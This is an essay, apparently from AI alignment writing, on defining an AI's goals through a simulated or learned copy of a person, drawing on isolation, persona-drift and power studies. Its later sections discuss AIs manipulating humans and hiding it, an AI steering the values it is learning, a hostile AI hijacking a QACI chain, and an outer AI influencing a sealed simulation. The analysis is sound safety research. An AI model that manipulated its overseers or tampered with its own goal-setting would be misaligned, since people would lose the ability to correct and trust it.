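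Another commenter distrusted reflection itself. If someone's grand theory of society implies that they should kill a class of people to bring about a golden age, their gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Few people have gut feelings that deserve much trust about whether the player may switch the game off, or whether it helps to save the game first or to know that identical creatures are living in another copy. Dai later suggested using gut feelings and reasoning as checks on each other.

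Three hundred years alone with an unlimited library would put a lot of strain on those checks. Suppose one argument in 100,000 is wrong but so persuasive that neither Ruth's instincts nor her reasoning would reject it. If her copy considers ten new arguments a day, it will meet about eleven of these in 300 years, while Ruth might well never meet one in her lifetime. The figures are invented, but even a low rate of such arguments becomes a problem for someone who reads for long enough. In the copy's favour, a commenter pointed out that explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones it evolved in. The copy would also have time to discover some of its mistakes, unless it had accepted a bad argument for not looking.

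### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, thinks that people in an ideal environment might become twisted in ways that nobody can yet predict. Social pressures there might become harmful, or the inhabitants might fall for a "siren world", a future that looks wonderful to them but is terrible. Designers can take precautions but can't guarantee that they will work. Armstrong concludes that the procedure can't serve as the definition of human values, because if people outside can already describe how its answer might be wrong, they must be using some other standard of what is right.

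The main reply in that discussion was that the idealised people can themselves think about these failures and prevent any they foresee. They could develop a theory of how groups like theirs go wrong, then quarantine part of the community and examine it from outside.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since it leaves every problem to our wiser selves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust idealised versions of other people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Adding many different people would help, but a larger group has more social dynamics that can fail. When someone asked why people today are in a better position to solve these problems, he answered that we understand our current pressures much better than those on simulated people, and that we agree more with our present values than with values a simulated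 self might one day hold. He would therefore settle as many questions about values as possible beforehand and leave the technical ones for later.

Another participant thought the idealised people need only enough preparation to start with the critical considerations, from which they could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of human values would directly supply some of those considerations. This seems a reasonable compromise. Ruth could read about siren worlds and group pressure before the scan, so her copy would know about them from the start. That would protect the copy only against failures people have already thought of, and Armstrong was most worried about unforeseen ones.

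### People in long isolation

People sometimes live for long periods in small closed groups, though no experiment has put a person in a perfect virtual village. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* followed a team through ten months at an Antarctic station. The members wore sensors that detected who was close to whom, and repeatedly answered questions about conflict, loneliness and mistrust. Strain between them grew, subgroups formed, and they became more suspicious even though they stayed physically close.

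These people may also have coped better than most would. According to *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of such research, Antarctic crews are mostly highly educated male volunteers, rigorously selected and trained for difficult situations, so results from these crews are likely to underestimate many other people's reactions to sudden isolation. But the crews cannot leave during the winter even if they want or need to, which makes their position more like the copy's.

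*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes a longer confinement in Moscow, where six men spent 520 days from June 2010 in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility, simulating a journey to Mars. All six finished without major health problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, which compares the mission with a later Chinese experiment. An earlier 105-day trial had not changed the crew's sleep or how stressed they felt. So confinement with a few companions and a full timetable does not have to make people ill, at least when organisers choose the participants well.

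Prisoners in solitary confinement are more like a copy that is completely alone. Psychiatrists who have interviewed such prisoners describe anxiety, hallucinations and difficulty concentrating. But prisoners are being punished, often with little to do, and some were already unwell. A copy with a library, a garden and a purpose would have an easier time, so the prisoners' symptoms are better evidence of the risks of a badly designed environment than of how a copy would fare in any environment.

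Isolation could also affect health and moral judgement differently. *Dissociating the Multiple Psychological Processes in Everyday Moral Decision-Making* reports that people who were more socially isolated tended to make more altruistic choices in everyday moral dilemmas. This is a correlation between traits, and nobody was confined, so it doesn't show that isolation makes people kinder, but it is a reason not to assume that loneliness must make them selfish.

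The growing suspicion in Antarctica is the most relevant of these results for a value proxy. A copy that came to distrust its companions might return a utility function that gives great weight to security and little to freedom. The finding is also relevant to Dai's environment, because a small group of friends in a closed village is confined much like an Antarctic crew. A simulated town of many thousands would resemble such a crew less, but the designers would have to copy all the inhabitants.

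Asking people the same moral questions before and after a long confinement would help, but even that would cover only a small part of what the scheme requires. The 520 days in Moscow are about 0.5% of three hundred years. Designers could choose someone who tolerates isolation unusually well, but such a person may need other people less than most do, and the AI would take on that trait.

### Speed and drift

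An emulation might run much faster than a brain. Inside a closed simulation, the copy wouldn't notice until it tried to talk to someone outside, because its surroundings would speed up with it. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through three hundred years in about 110 days. If it wrote to Ruth and she answered the next day, it would wait 2.7 years for her reply. A fast copy would therefore have to deliberate without talking to living people or slow down for every conversation.

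How far a copy's attitudes drift over the years depends on whether the changes go in a consistent direction. Suppose that each year in the room moves one attitude by one point on a scale from 0 to 100. If small random influences cause the moves, like the noise that makes two runs of an emulation diverge, each move is equally likely to go up or down, and after 300 years the attitude will typically be about √300, or 17 points, from where it started. If isolation instead makes the copy steadily more suspicious, every move goes the same way, and its suspicion could reach the end of the scale within a century.

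Designers can avoid most of this by never letting a copy run for long. One commenter on Dai's proposal noted that a model of a person could be useful even if it stayed sane for only an hour of continuous operation. The difficulty is getting centuries of thought from copies that each run for an hour or a day.

### A tree of short consultations

Christiano's answer, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), is a hypothetical machine that answers any question exactly as a certain person would if that person had the same machine. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". If the person is Ruth, she is in effect consulting a copy of herself when she asks the machine something, and that copy can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", although he said it had plenty of problems.

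A reader asked how such a process could ever finish. It can finish if each copy answers the questions it finds easy and divides the others into smaller ones, but not if every copy passes its question on unchanged. In another reader's example, someone who can't prove a theorem works out that three simpler results would be enough, and asks the machine to prove each one. A copy that receives one of these may divide it again, and so on until the pieces are simple enough to prove directly. Each copy then combines the proofs it asked for and returns the result to whoever asked it.

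In a tree with ten levels, where each copy can think for a day and ask ten questions, there are

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion copies,

which together do about three million years of thinking. None of them lives more than a day after the scan, so none has time to become lonely or to forget Ruth's life. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, if copies could also refer to material without having to read all of it. He added that most people weren't so optimistic. The reader who had asked about this size pointed out that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

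Moral questions may be harder to divide into parts than theorems. Anyone can check one part of a proof without understanding why the rest matters. But Ruth's opinion about future generations might change only after months of reading, as she gradually reweighs many considerations together. A copy of her with only one day would receive ten short reports and might never change its opinion.

The tree also spreads mistakes. Let e be the chance that a copy makes a mistake of its own, and let c be the share of wrong answers from below that it notices and corrects. Suppose that any wrong answer it misses makes its own answer wrong. With ten questions per copy, the expected number of uncorrected mistakes in an answer at level k, counting from the bottom, is

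Eₖ = e + 10 × (1 − c) × Eₖ₋₁, with E₁ = e.

The results depend most on whether 10 × (1 − c) is above or below 1. If e is 0.0001, the results at the top of the ten levels are as follows.

| Wrong answers that copies notice | Expected mistakes in the final answer |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 244 |

Mistakes stay rare however deep the tree goes if the copies are careful, but multiply if the copies are slightly less careful. Asking several copies the same question would catch careless slips, but not mistakes that Ruth tends to make.

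Another weakness of the definition is that, without a limit on the number of levels, more than one set of answers may satisfy it. HCH only requires the answers to be consistent with each other. A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gave it, each would be responding exactly as it would after reading it, so the definition would be satisfied. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined if the questions can go on forever, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work. A fixed number of levels solves this, since the copies at the bottom answer without help and their answers determine all the others.

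### One day, asked again and again

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), for which Leake and Persson later wrote the mathematics, uses a chain instead of a tree. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large file of random data, about a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to the user, say Ruth, who spends a day with it and sends back a file of her own. The random file identifies that day, because no other moment in history contains it, and what Ruth writes on the real day hardly matters.

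The AI's goal then refers to what Ruth would have sent back if the file had instead contained the question "What should the utility function be?" She couldn't answer that in a day, but she could write down her progress and ask for another day on which she finds those notes in place of the random file. If R(q) is what Ruth would send back after a day with file q, the chain is

A₁ = R(the question), A₂ = R(A₁), A₃ = R(A₂), …

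and it stops when one of these hypothetical Ruths marks her answer as final. Leake would also let her ask for branching chains, such as fifty separate lines of thought whose results go to one last reader. The AI may simulate these days in detail or only estimate what she would write. Ruth's real day is over before the AI begins to act, so it can't influence her.

For the problems in this section, the plan has a large advantage over Christiano's quiet room, because each hypothetical Ruth has her own body, her usual lunch and her colleagues down the corridor. The only strange thing is the file, although it does tell her that she is hypothetical. But every step in the chain repeats the same day, so if Ruth had a headache that morning, or had just quarrelled with her husband, it would affect a thousand years of thought. Leake suggests recording many intervals and choosing among them at random,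 making the intervals longer, and including other people, all of which would reduce this bias.

Critics worried more about accidents. On one of the days, a truck might hit Ruth before she sends anything back. She might spill coffee on the keyboard and send a garbled command, which the AI would obey. Somebody else in her hypothetical world might build a dangerous AI that realises where it is and takes over the answer file. If the chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per day, a chain covering 300 years has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a chain of a million days has a 63% chance. Leake's remedy is to ask a thousand versions of Ruth slight variations of each question and discard missing or garbled replies. This deals with the truck and the coffee, but Leake acknowledged that it might not stop a hostile AI, which could take over all thousand replies.

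Persuasive bad ideas are also hard to stop. A chain passes each answer to only one reader, so ordinary mistakes don't multiply as they do in a tree. If each Ruth catches half the errors in her notes, the expected number never rises above twice the number she makes in a day. But she won't catch an error that convinces her. Leake had no answer to persuasive ideas taking over the process, but thought it unlikely enough that the plan still has promise. Although Ruth begins each day fresh, her notes build on those from earlier days. After ten thousand days, they might lead her in a few hours to a conclusion that took the earlier Ruths years to reach, and she would have no time to check the reasoning behind it.

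Designers could combine the two approaches by letting some copies think for decades in a good environment, then having a copy fresh from the scan judge whether Ruth would accept how their views had changed. This would apply the quarantine idea from the reply to Armstrong, with a judge whom the environment had not affected. But in a day she could read only a summary, and if the long-lived copies wrote it, she would have to trust the people she was supposed to examine.

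### Language models that lose their character

A learned model of Ruth can drift for a more mechanical reason. If it runs on a language model that was given a description of her, the description becomes a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, and the language model may gradually stop following it. Researchers call this persona drift.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven language models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one. The characters' knowledge, style and personality all faded, and the models behaved more as they did with no character assigned. By the end, the characters' answers had 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished them from the model's ordinary answers. One model playing a witch at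 first answered a harmless request by describing how to stage a massacre for television with "the lingering smell of blood". After 102 rounds, it refused the same request.

The character faded less in larger models, but it faded somewhat even in the largest. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. This is a concern for a value proxy, whose job is to work on a problem rather than answer questions about being Ruth.

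Newer models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. They tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and several ways of keeping the student in character. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. Four language models rated how strongly the student showed symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

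| Help the model received | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description again, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description again, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

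Without reminders, the student's symptoms almost disappeared after 14 replies. This may be partly because a student who has already described a distracting lesson has less left to mention, but that wouldn't explain why reminders helped so much.

Training a model on a person's words seems to work better than describing the person to it. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. Recognisability changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 for models that relied on descriptions and 0.080 for models further trained on such meetings. The trained models' speakers often became more recognisable as a meeting went on, perhaps because the growing transcript increasingly resembled the training data. A copy reflecting on an AI's goals might not get this benefit, because its transcript would be unlike anything in Ruth's records.

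The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models along a direction that separates their usual assistant character from other roles. The models moved away from the assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and stayed stable when they helped with programming. But in the experiments with fictional characters, the models moved back towards the assistant. A model playing Ruth through centuries of moral philosophy might therefore lose her character without reliably returning to the assistant's, and designers could not then predict whose values it would end up with.

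Copies in Christiano's room would have only one another to consult, and that may not keep them steady. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the model Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, and in which telling models to debate made their characters less stable. It also discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

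Short runs suit learned models because restarting the model with a fresh description of Ruth removes whatever has built up in the conversation. Designers who need a longer run can at least measure the drift. Before each turn, *SPASM* (2026) gives the model a fixed set of questions about the character and compares the answers with those it gave at the start. The questions go in a separate call and never enter the conversation, whereas a living person would remember being questioned.

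Correcting the drift is harder than detecting it. The most successful method that Leins and colleagues tried compared the student's current behaviour with its behaviour in the first few turns and told the model how to return to it. That works for a student whose symptoms should stay the same. If designers used it on Ruth's copy, they would keep returning the copy to the opinions Ruth held when they made it, including those that three hundred years of thought were supposed to improve.

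## What great influence does to the copy's judgement

Even if the designers find surroundings that keep Ruth's copy sane and kind for as long as it needs to think, the copy still has to decide what a powerful AI will do with the future. No living person has ever had that much influence. Ruth earned her reputation among people who could refuse her, argue with her or stop seeing her, but none of them has any power over the copy when it defines the AI's goal. Anyone who wants a different future also has a much stronger reason to manipulate the copy than most people ever had to manipulate Ruth.

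### Friendliness between equals

Issawiki's *Human safety problem* uses the term for a weakness in people that corresponds to a known weakness in AI systems. For example, distributional shift in AI corresponds to the mismatch between modern life and the conditions in which humans evolved. The entry quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

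It also quotes a commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* who suggests that human friendliness is largely instrumental. People are friendly because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and the friendliness often ends when one of them gains a lot of power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would become unfriendly as its power grew, even if nobody manipulated it.

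A simple model of repeated dealings shows how this could happen. Suppose Ruth could gain g today by cheating a colleague. If he retaliates, she loses L in every later period, and she discounts a loss by a factor δ, a number below 1, for each period she has to wait for it. Let c be how much she minds hurting him, in the same units. She treats him well if

c + δL / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

With g = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.9, the threat of retaliation is worth 18, so Ruth behaves well even if c is 0. If the colleague can't retaliate, L is 0, and she behaves well only if c is at least 10. Someone who watched her at work for thirty years might never learn whether she would behave well without that threat.

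The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. *Why Be Moral?* reprints its passage about Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

One weakness in the argument is that the reason a trait evolved can differ from what a person wants. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped to spread their genes, but parents who learn this don't stop loving their children. Some evolutionary psychologists also explain friendship without assuming that friends keep track of favours. People most need help when they are least able to return the favour, so anyone who helps only to get something back has little reason to help them then. Friends who value them for their own sake will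 still help, so evolution may have favoured people who form such attachments. If Ruth's friendliness is like this, her c is high, and her friendliness could survive the loss of every equal she had.

### What experiments on power found

Economists have tested something close to the loss of L. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse. Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) combined the results of 37 papers on the ultimatum game and found that proposers offered about 40% on average. Engel's 2011 analysis of dictator games, which covered more than 20,000 people, found that proposers gave away about 28%.

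The drop from 40% to 28% suggests that part of people's generosity depends on the other player's power to refuse, though most of it remains without that power. The average is a poor guide to any one person, since about 36% of Engel's dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. In a later meta-analysis, Larney and colleagues (2019) found that dictators gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. The largest sums in such experiments are worth a few months' pay at most, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would divide the future.

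In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed that having power makes people attend more to rewards and act with less restraint, while lacking it makes them watchful and inhibited. One example they gave was an unpublished experiment in which the experimenters randomly chose one student in each group of three to judge the other two. When someone brought in a plate of five cookies, the judges were more likely than the others to take a second one and to chew with their mouths open.

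If power mainly removes restraint, its effect should depend on what the person was restraining. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* They measured the moral identity of about a hundred students, or how central traits such as fairness and compassion were to their self-image. Some students then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pot of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but nobody could win if the students emptied the pot.

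| | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about an ordinary day | about 6.5 points | about 6.5 points |
| Wrote about having power | about 7.5 points | about 5.5 points |

The average effect of power in this table is zero if the two groups are the same size. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. More assertive people were more likely to say they had recently cheated their employer if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

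Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found a similar split with a different method. They seated some participants in a professor's chair and others in a visitor's chair, then let them divide a set of tasks between themselves and someone who had not yet arrived. In the professor's chair, people who generally cared about others' needs took on more of the work, while people who thought of relationships as exchanges left more for the other person.

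*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, by Bendahan and colleagues (2015), describes two experiments in which leaders in a game for real money had complete control over everyone's pay and could increase their own at a cost to the group as a whole. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this when they had more followers or a wider choice of actions. The second, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over time. Those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

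These results need caution because research on feelings of power has replicated poorly. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that expansive postures changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found neither effect, though participants said they felt more powerful. Lammers and colleagues (2017) found that writing about a powerful moment, the method DeCelles and colleagues used, works less well when people find such a moment hard to recall. Schaerer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many experiments compare people who have power only with people who lack it, so a difference may come from those who lack it. DeCelles and colleagues avoided that problem by including the ordinary day, but they found a difference of only about two points between small groups of students.

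Unlike anyone in these experiments, the copy has more influence than any leader but lives in a room that other people designed and depends on them for everything. Keltner and colleagues' theory concerns how powerful a person feels, and the copy could easily feel powerless. It might then be anxious and watchful rather than greedy, which would distort its judgement in a different way.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

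If power only brings out traits a person already has, designers could deal with much of this problem by choosing the right person. The table from DeCelles and colleagues supports this approach to some extent, because a questionnaire that students completed before they thought about power predicted who would take more. Thinking about power had a situation effect, as defined in the first section, on both groups, but for people with a strong moral identity it changed their behaviour in a way the original might welcome.

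Bendahan and colleagues' study of leaders suggests that choosing an honest person mainly delays corruption. In an invented example, an honest leader starts by abusing power in 5% of decisions and a less honest one in 25%, and both rates rise by 2 percentage points a round. After ten rounds, the honest leader abuses power as often as the other did at the start. That may be acceptable in a game that lasts an hour, but not for a copy that reflects for three centuries.

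But the leaders may not have changed as people. Leaders with more followers and more options can also have more to take, and someone with fixed values may take a large sum after turning down a small one. Leaders may also have learned during the game that nobody would punish them. In the model of repeated dealings, that would lower L and leave c unchanged. To show that c had fallen, an experimenter would have to return the leaders to an equal position and see whether they had become worse colleagues.

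A study of politicians in Zambia better separates the effect of power from the kind of people who win it. Enemark and colleagues (2016) compared people who had narrowly won an election with people who had narrowly lost, because luck largely decides close elections. In games for money, those who had held office were more likely to return a favour, so power seems to have made them better at cooperating. But elected politicians depend on colleagues and voters, so holding office gave the winners more practice in dealing with people who could help or harm them, whereas the copy would have no such people to deal with.

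The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 used to be the standard proof that power changes people. Students randomly assigned to act as guards became cruel to those acting as prisoners. Later research found that the organisers had coached the guards, which makes the experiment much weaker evidence. In 2007 Carnahan and McFarland placed two kinds of newspaper advertisement, one for a study of "prison life" and one without those words. The people who answered the first were on average more aggressive and authoritarian, and less empathetic. This matters for choosing a value proxy because people who volunteer to decide what an AI should value may want power more than others do.

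People might also lie on any test the designers announced. Students had no reason to lie on a questionnaire about moral identity, but someone who wanted to define an AI's goal would have a very strong one. Ruth's behaviour years before anyone thought of copying her is better evidence. Her treatment of people who could do nothing for her, such as a confused patient or a junior colleague about to leave, is especially useful because L was already close to 0 in those dealings.

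Yudkowsky has shown some confidence that well-chosen people could be trusted with great power. He once called Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, reasonably aligned, and wrote that he would be fairly comfortable if somebody gave them the keys to the universe, expecting them to hand the keys back later. A value proxy that returns a utility function people cannot change can't hand back power in the same way, because its answer governs the AI permanently. Designers who worry about this could ask a copy for something more limited, such as a goal that people can revise, although the copy would still have to agree to give up its influence.

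### How much a slightly selfish copy would keep

Evidence about small temptations doesn't show what a mildly selfish person would do with an enormous one. That depends on how much weight they give their own interests and how much it takes to satisfy them.

Let s be the share of the future's resources that the copy would keep for itself, and w the weight it gives to its own interests, with 1 − w for everyone else's. Suppose first that each extra unit is worth the same however much one has. The copy then maximises

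w·s + (1 − w)·(1 − s).

Each unit increase in s changes this by 2w − 1, so the copy keeps everything if w is above one half and nothing if w is below one half, where the change is negative.

Now suppose that each doubling of what somebody has adds the same amount of satisfaction. The copy maximises

w·log(s) + (1 − w)·log(1 − s).

If a copy puts weight w on itself, the best share s of the future for it to keep satisfies w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), which gives s = w. A copy that puts a weight of 5% on itself therefore keeps 5% of the future.

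For self-regard that is soon satisfied, let k be a very small share and suppose the copy maximises

w·(1 − e^(−s/k)) + (1 − w)·(1 − s).

Once s is several times k, more resources barely increase the first term. The best s is k × ln(w / (k(1 − w))). In the last column below, k is one billionth.

| Weight on itself | Each unit worth the same | Each doubling worth the same | Soon satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
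| 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 0.0000018% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 40% | 0.0000020% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% | 0.0000021% |

If the world's eight billion people had equal shares, 0.0000018% of the total would be about 142 people's shares. A person with that much would be very rich, but everyone else would barely notice the loss.

Ordinary life may not show which of these formulas fits Ruth. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and gives away $5,000. She may be someone who keeps 90% of whatever she gets, or someone who wants about $45,000 and has no use for more. If her income doubles, she will give away $10,000 in the first case and $55,000 in the second. Designers could learn a good deal from what she did after a large raise or an inheritance, but they would still be extrapolating from a doubling to an increase of many billions of times.

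The shape also determines how much harm a small effect of power would do. If each unit is worth the same and power raises Ruth's w from 0.49 to 0.51, she goes from keeping nothing to keeping everything. With the same change, everyone else loses 2% of the future under the logarithmic formula and almost nothing under the last formula. So a person with modest wants may be a safer choice than a person with a slightly lower w whose wants have no natural limit.

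### What a copy can gain from an answer

A defender of indirect normativity can reply that the copy owns nothing and is not paid for its judgement. Experiments in which leaders take other people's money may therefore be irrelevant, because someone who cannot profit from a judgement has much less reason to corrupt it.

The reply works for narrow questions, such as how to divide medical resources among strangers. It fails when the answer is a whole utility function, because the copy can write its own interests into the function. Even a copy that exists only as a definition can ask for a place in the real world, as discussed in the section on copies' interests. The function could also reserve 5% of all resources for Ruth's successors, and the AI would follow that provision as faithfully as the rest.

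Designers could search the answer for clauses about Ruth, but a function that favours people like her would be harder to detect. If she loves quiet and scholarship, her copy might give the highest scores to a world of contemplative minds without mentioning her, and it might sincerely believe that such minds live better lives.

Losing her equals could also weaken her tolerance. Ruth may think her neighbours' religion is foolish and still defend their right to practise it, partly because she has to live beside them and would want the same protection. Her copy needs no protection from anyone, and it could decide after long thought, without any selfish motive, that the future would be better without that religion. A low w would not prevent this, because w measures only how the copy weighs itself against others, and a copy that cares very much about other people may still want to run their lives.

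Asking copies of many different people could restore part of what Ruth lost, since none of them could decide alone. They would have to bargain, so even those with little sympathy for one another would have reasons to compromise. This is one of the better arguments for including more people, as CEV does. But bargaining protects only the participants, who could agree to neglect everyone else, such as animals or people not yet born, unless some participant cared about them.

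### When helpful AIs mislead the copy

The copy's importance also gives others a reason to exploit its mistakes, whether their intentions are good or bad. Wei Dai described both cases in a post dated 16 December 2018, collected under LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. He started from adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs that look ordinary but make a system fail badly. For example, an image classifier may label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a few pixels are altered. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such flaws.

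An AI that was trying to help people could accidentally find inputs on which their judgement fails. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer options that parts of their minds couldn't resist, like much stronger versions of today's addictive games. While working out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for these inputs.

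Ruth's copy could encounter this in the quiet room if it built an AI to help it think. Suppose the copy would mistake a terrible future for a wonderful one in one proposal out of ten million. If it considered ten proposals a day for 300 years without help, it would have about a 10% chance of meeting such a proposal. If a helper searched a billion proposals for the ones the copy would rate highest, it would come across about a hundred of these. They could well fill the top of the list, ahead of every future that was merely good, even though the helper had followed its instructions exactly.

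A commenter asked Dai how anyone's values could be wrong by their own standard. If a person prefers one strange future to another, even at random, there seems to be nothing for them to be wrong about. Dai answered that it doesn't seem right to treat someone's random behaviour in very unfamiliar situations as their real values. Random extrapolations seemed to him more like values caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain than values people learned as children or can justify philosophically.

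The first section's standard supports him, because Ruth can reject a preference after learning that it came from a flaw in her judgement, even if she could not have noticed the flaw at the time. People often recognise such flaws later or with a friend's help. This also answers another commenter, who argued that either nobody can identify these cases, which makes the problem hopeless, or people can identify them and so are immune. With a value proxy, however, the AI may act before anyone has a chance to recognise the flaw.

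### When someone manipulates it on purpose

The other problem Dai raised was deliberate manipulation. He expected a world with many AIs, some serving other owners and some serving nobody, where people would have a strong incentive to change one another's values for their own benefit. They might do this even if the harm to others outweighed their own gain.

Manipulating a person's values seems easier than protecting them, because a manipulator can easily test a method by checking whether the target now holds the intended values. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest argument, and nobody knows how to specify that difference for a machine. Cutting off all contact would stop the manipulator, but Dai thought such isolation would badly harm a person's moral development.

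He also noticed that this contest favours people who are sure of themselves. They can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind, whereas someone who is morally uncertain needs to keep listening. Designers would want a value proxy to be open-minded, since they run the copy for centuries so that it can learn, but open-mindedness also makes Ruth easier to manipulate.

Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He said he disagreed mildly with Dai about priorities, including how much a researcher could achieve by working on the problem. Another researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly about whether they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai replied that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may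 be cases where ordinary people had already exploited such weaknesses in others without help from an AI.

Running more copies of Ruth would protect little against deception, because they share her weaknesses. In the same discussion, the researcher said that adversarial examples tend to work even on differently designed neural networks, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. If an argument deceived a thousand copies of Ruth, their agreement would look like strong evidence that the argument was sound.

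People disagree about how strongly an AI would want to manipulate the value proxy. Yudkowsky argues in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that manipulating humans and hiding it are useful for almost any goal, once an AI has even a rough model of what humans are and do. He expects that engineers could train a weak AI to stop manipulating people in ways they recognise, but that a much more capable version would find ways they can't recognise. An anonymous participant replied that manipulation depends on the goal the designers gave the AI, and that the designers would probably notice early if it tried to alter its own high-level goals. The second point is weaker if the AI also hides such attempts.

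Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI that learns its goal while acting on it must start with some motivations, because otherwise it would have no reason to learn anything. But most sets of values give an agent reason to preserve them, so the AI's current values give it a reason to influence what it learns next.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers how one might detect manipulation by an AI. An AI told to satisfy human preferences could use drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. If it turned them into fanatics for a particular goal, an observer might notice how precisely the change served that goal. But the AI could instead turn them into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. AIs with many different goals would do this, so the change wouldn't show which goal the AI had, and the proposed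 method of detection fails.

All of this applies directly to Christiano's 2021 version, which relies on living people. His earlier scheme defines the copy mathematically, so nobody can contact it, but people and AIs can still influence Ruth before the scan. Once they know that her brain will define an AI's goal, they have a strong reason to flatter, frighten or educate her, and the copy will inherit the effects. The designers would do better to choose her secretly, or to use a record made before anyone knew its purpose, although Ruth could not have consented to that use when it was made.

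### Whether the outer AI can reach into the room

Christiano published his scheme on 21 April 2012. Soon afterwards he, Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who also writes on decision theory, discussed whether the sealed room was really sealed. They used "outer AI" for the AI whose goal the simulated person defines.

Dai thought the outer AI might be able to make the person return a definition that was easy to maximise. If the person predicted what the AI would do, the AI's choice of policy would determine the prediction, and the prediction could affect the answer, even though the AI could not cause anything in the room. Suppose Ruth's copy worked out that the AI would cooperate with living people only if its goal were simple. The copy might then choose a simpler goal than it would have liked, and an AI that understood this could adopt that policy to influence the copy. Dai called this a pretty strong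 argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

Nesov answered that the outer AI has no control over a program that doesn't listen to it. Researchers often discuss how to keep a dangerous AI from getting out of a box, but here the people inside must keep the AI from getting in. He concluded that the simulation should take no input from the outer AI and return its result blindly. The people inside should not run a copy of the outer AI either, but he saw this as no extra problem because they should not run any dangerous AI.

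Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that once the people inside the simulation were powerful enough, they would let the AI in to control it. They could also return a utility function that refers to the AI's behaviour, which he thought was equivalent.

Nesov at first found this puzzling. He then argued that the outer AI is supposed to control how much utility the world contains, since that is what it means to pursue a goal, but must not control the people who are still deciding what counts as utility. Dai thought this was a useful safety rule rather than a fundamental boundary. He said the simulated researchers might relax it once they understood enough theory to do so safely, for example by partly simulating the outer AI to see what it would do under each definition of utility they were considering. Nesov accepted the point.

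Nesov's rule is a good starting position, and designers can enforce half of it. They can define the room so that it includes no input from the AI, but they can't stop Ruth's copy from thinking about the AI. The copy would also be irresponsible not to think about it. A utility function that sounds wise may have a loophole that only a very capable maximiser would find, and the copy can look for loopholes only by considering what such a maximiser would do.

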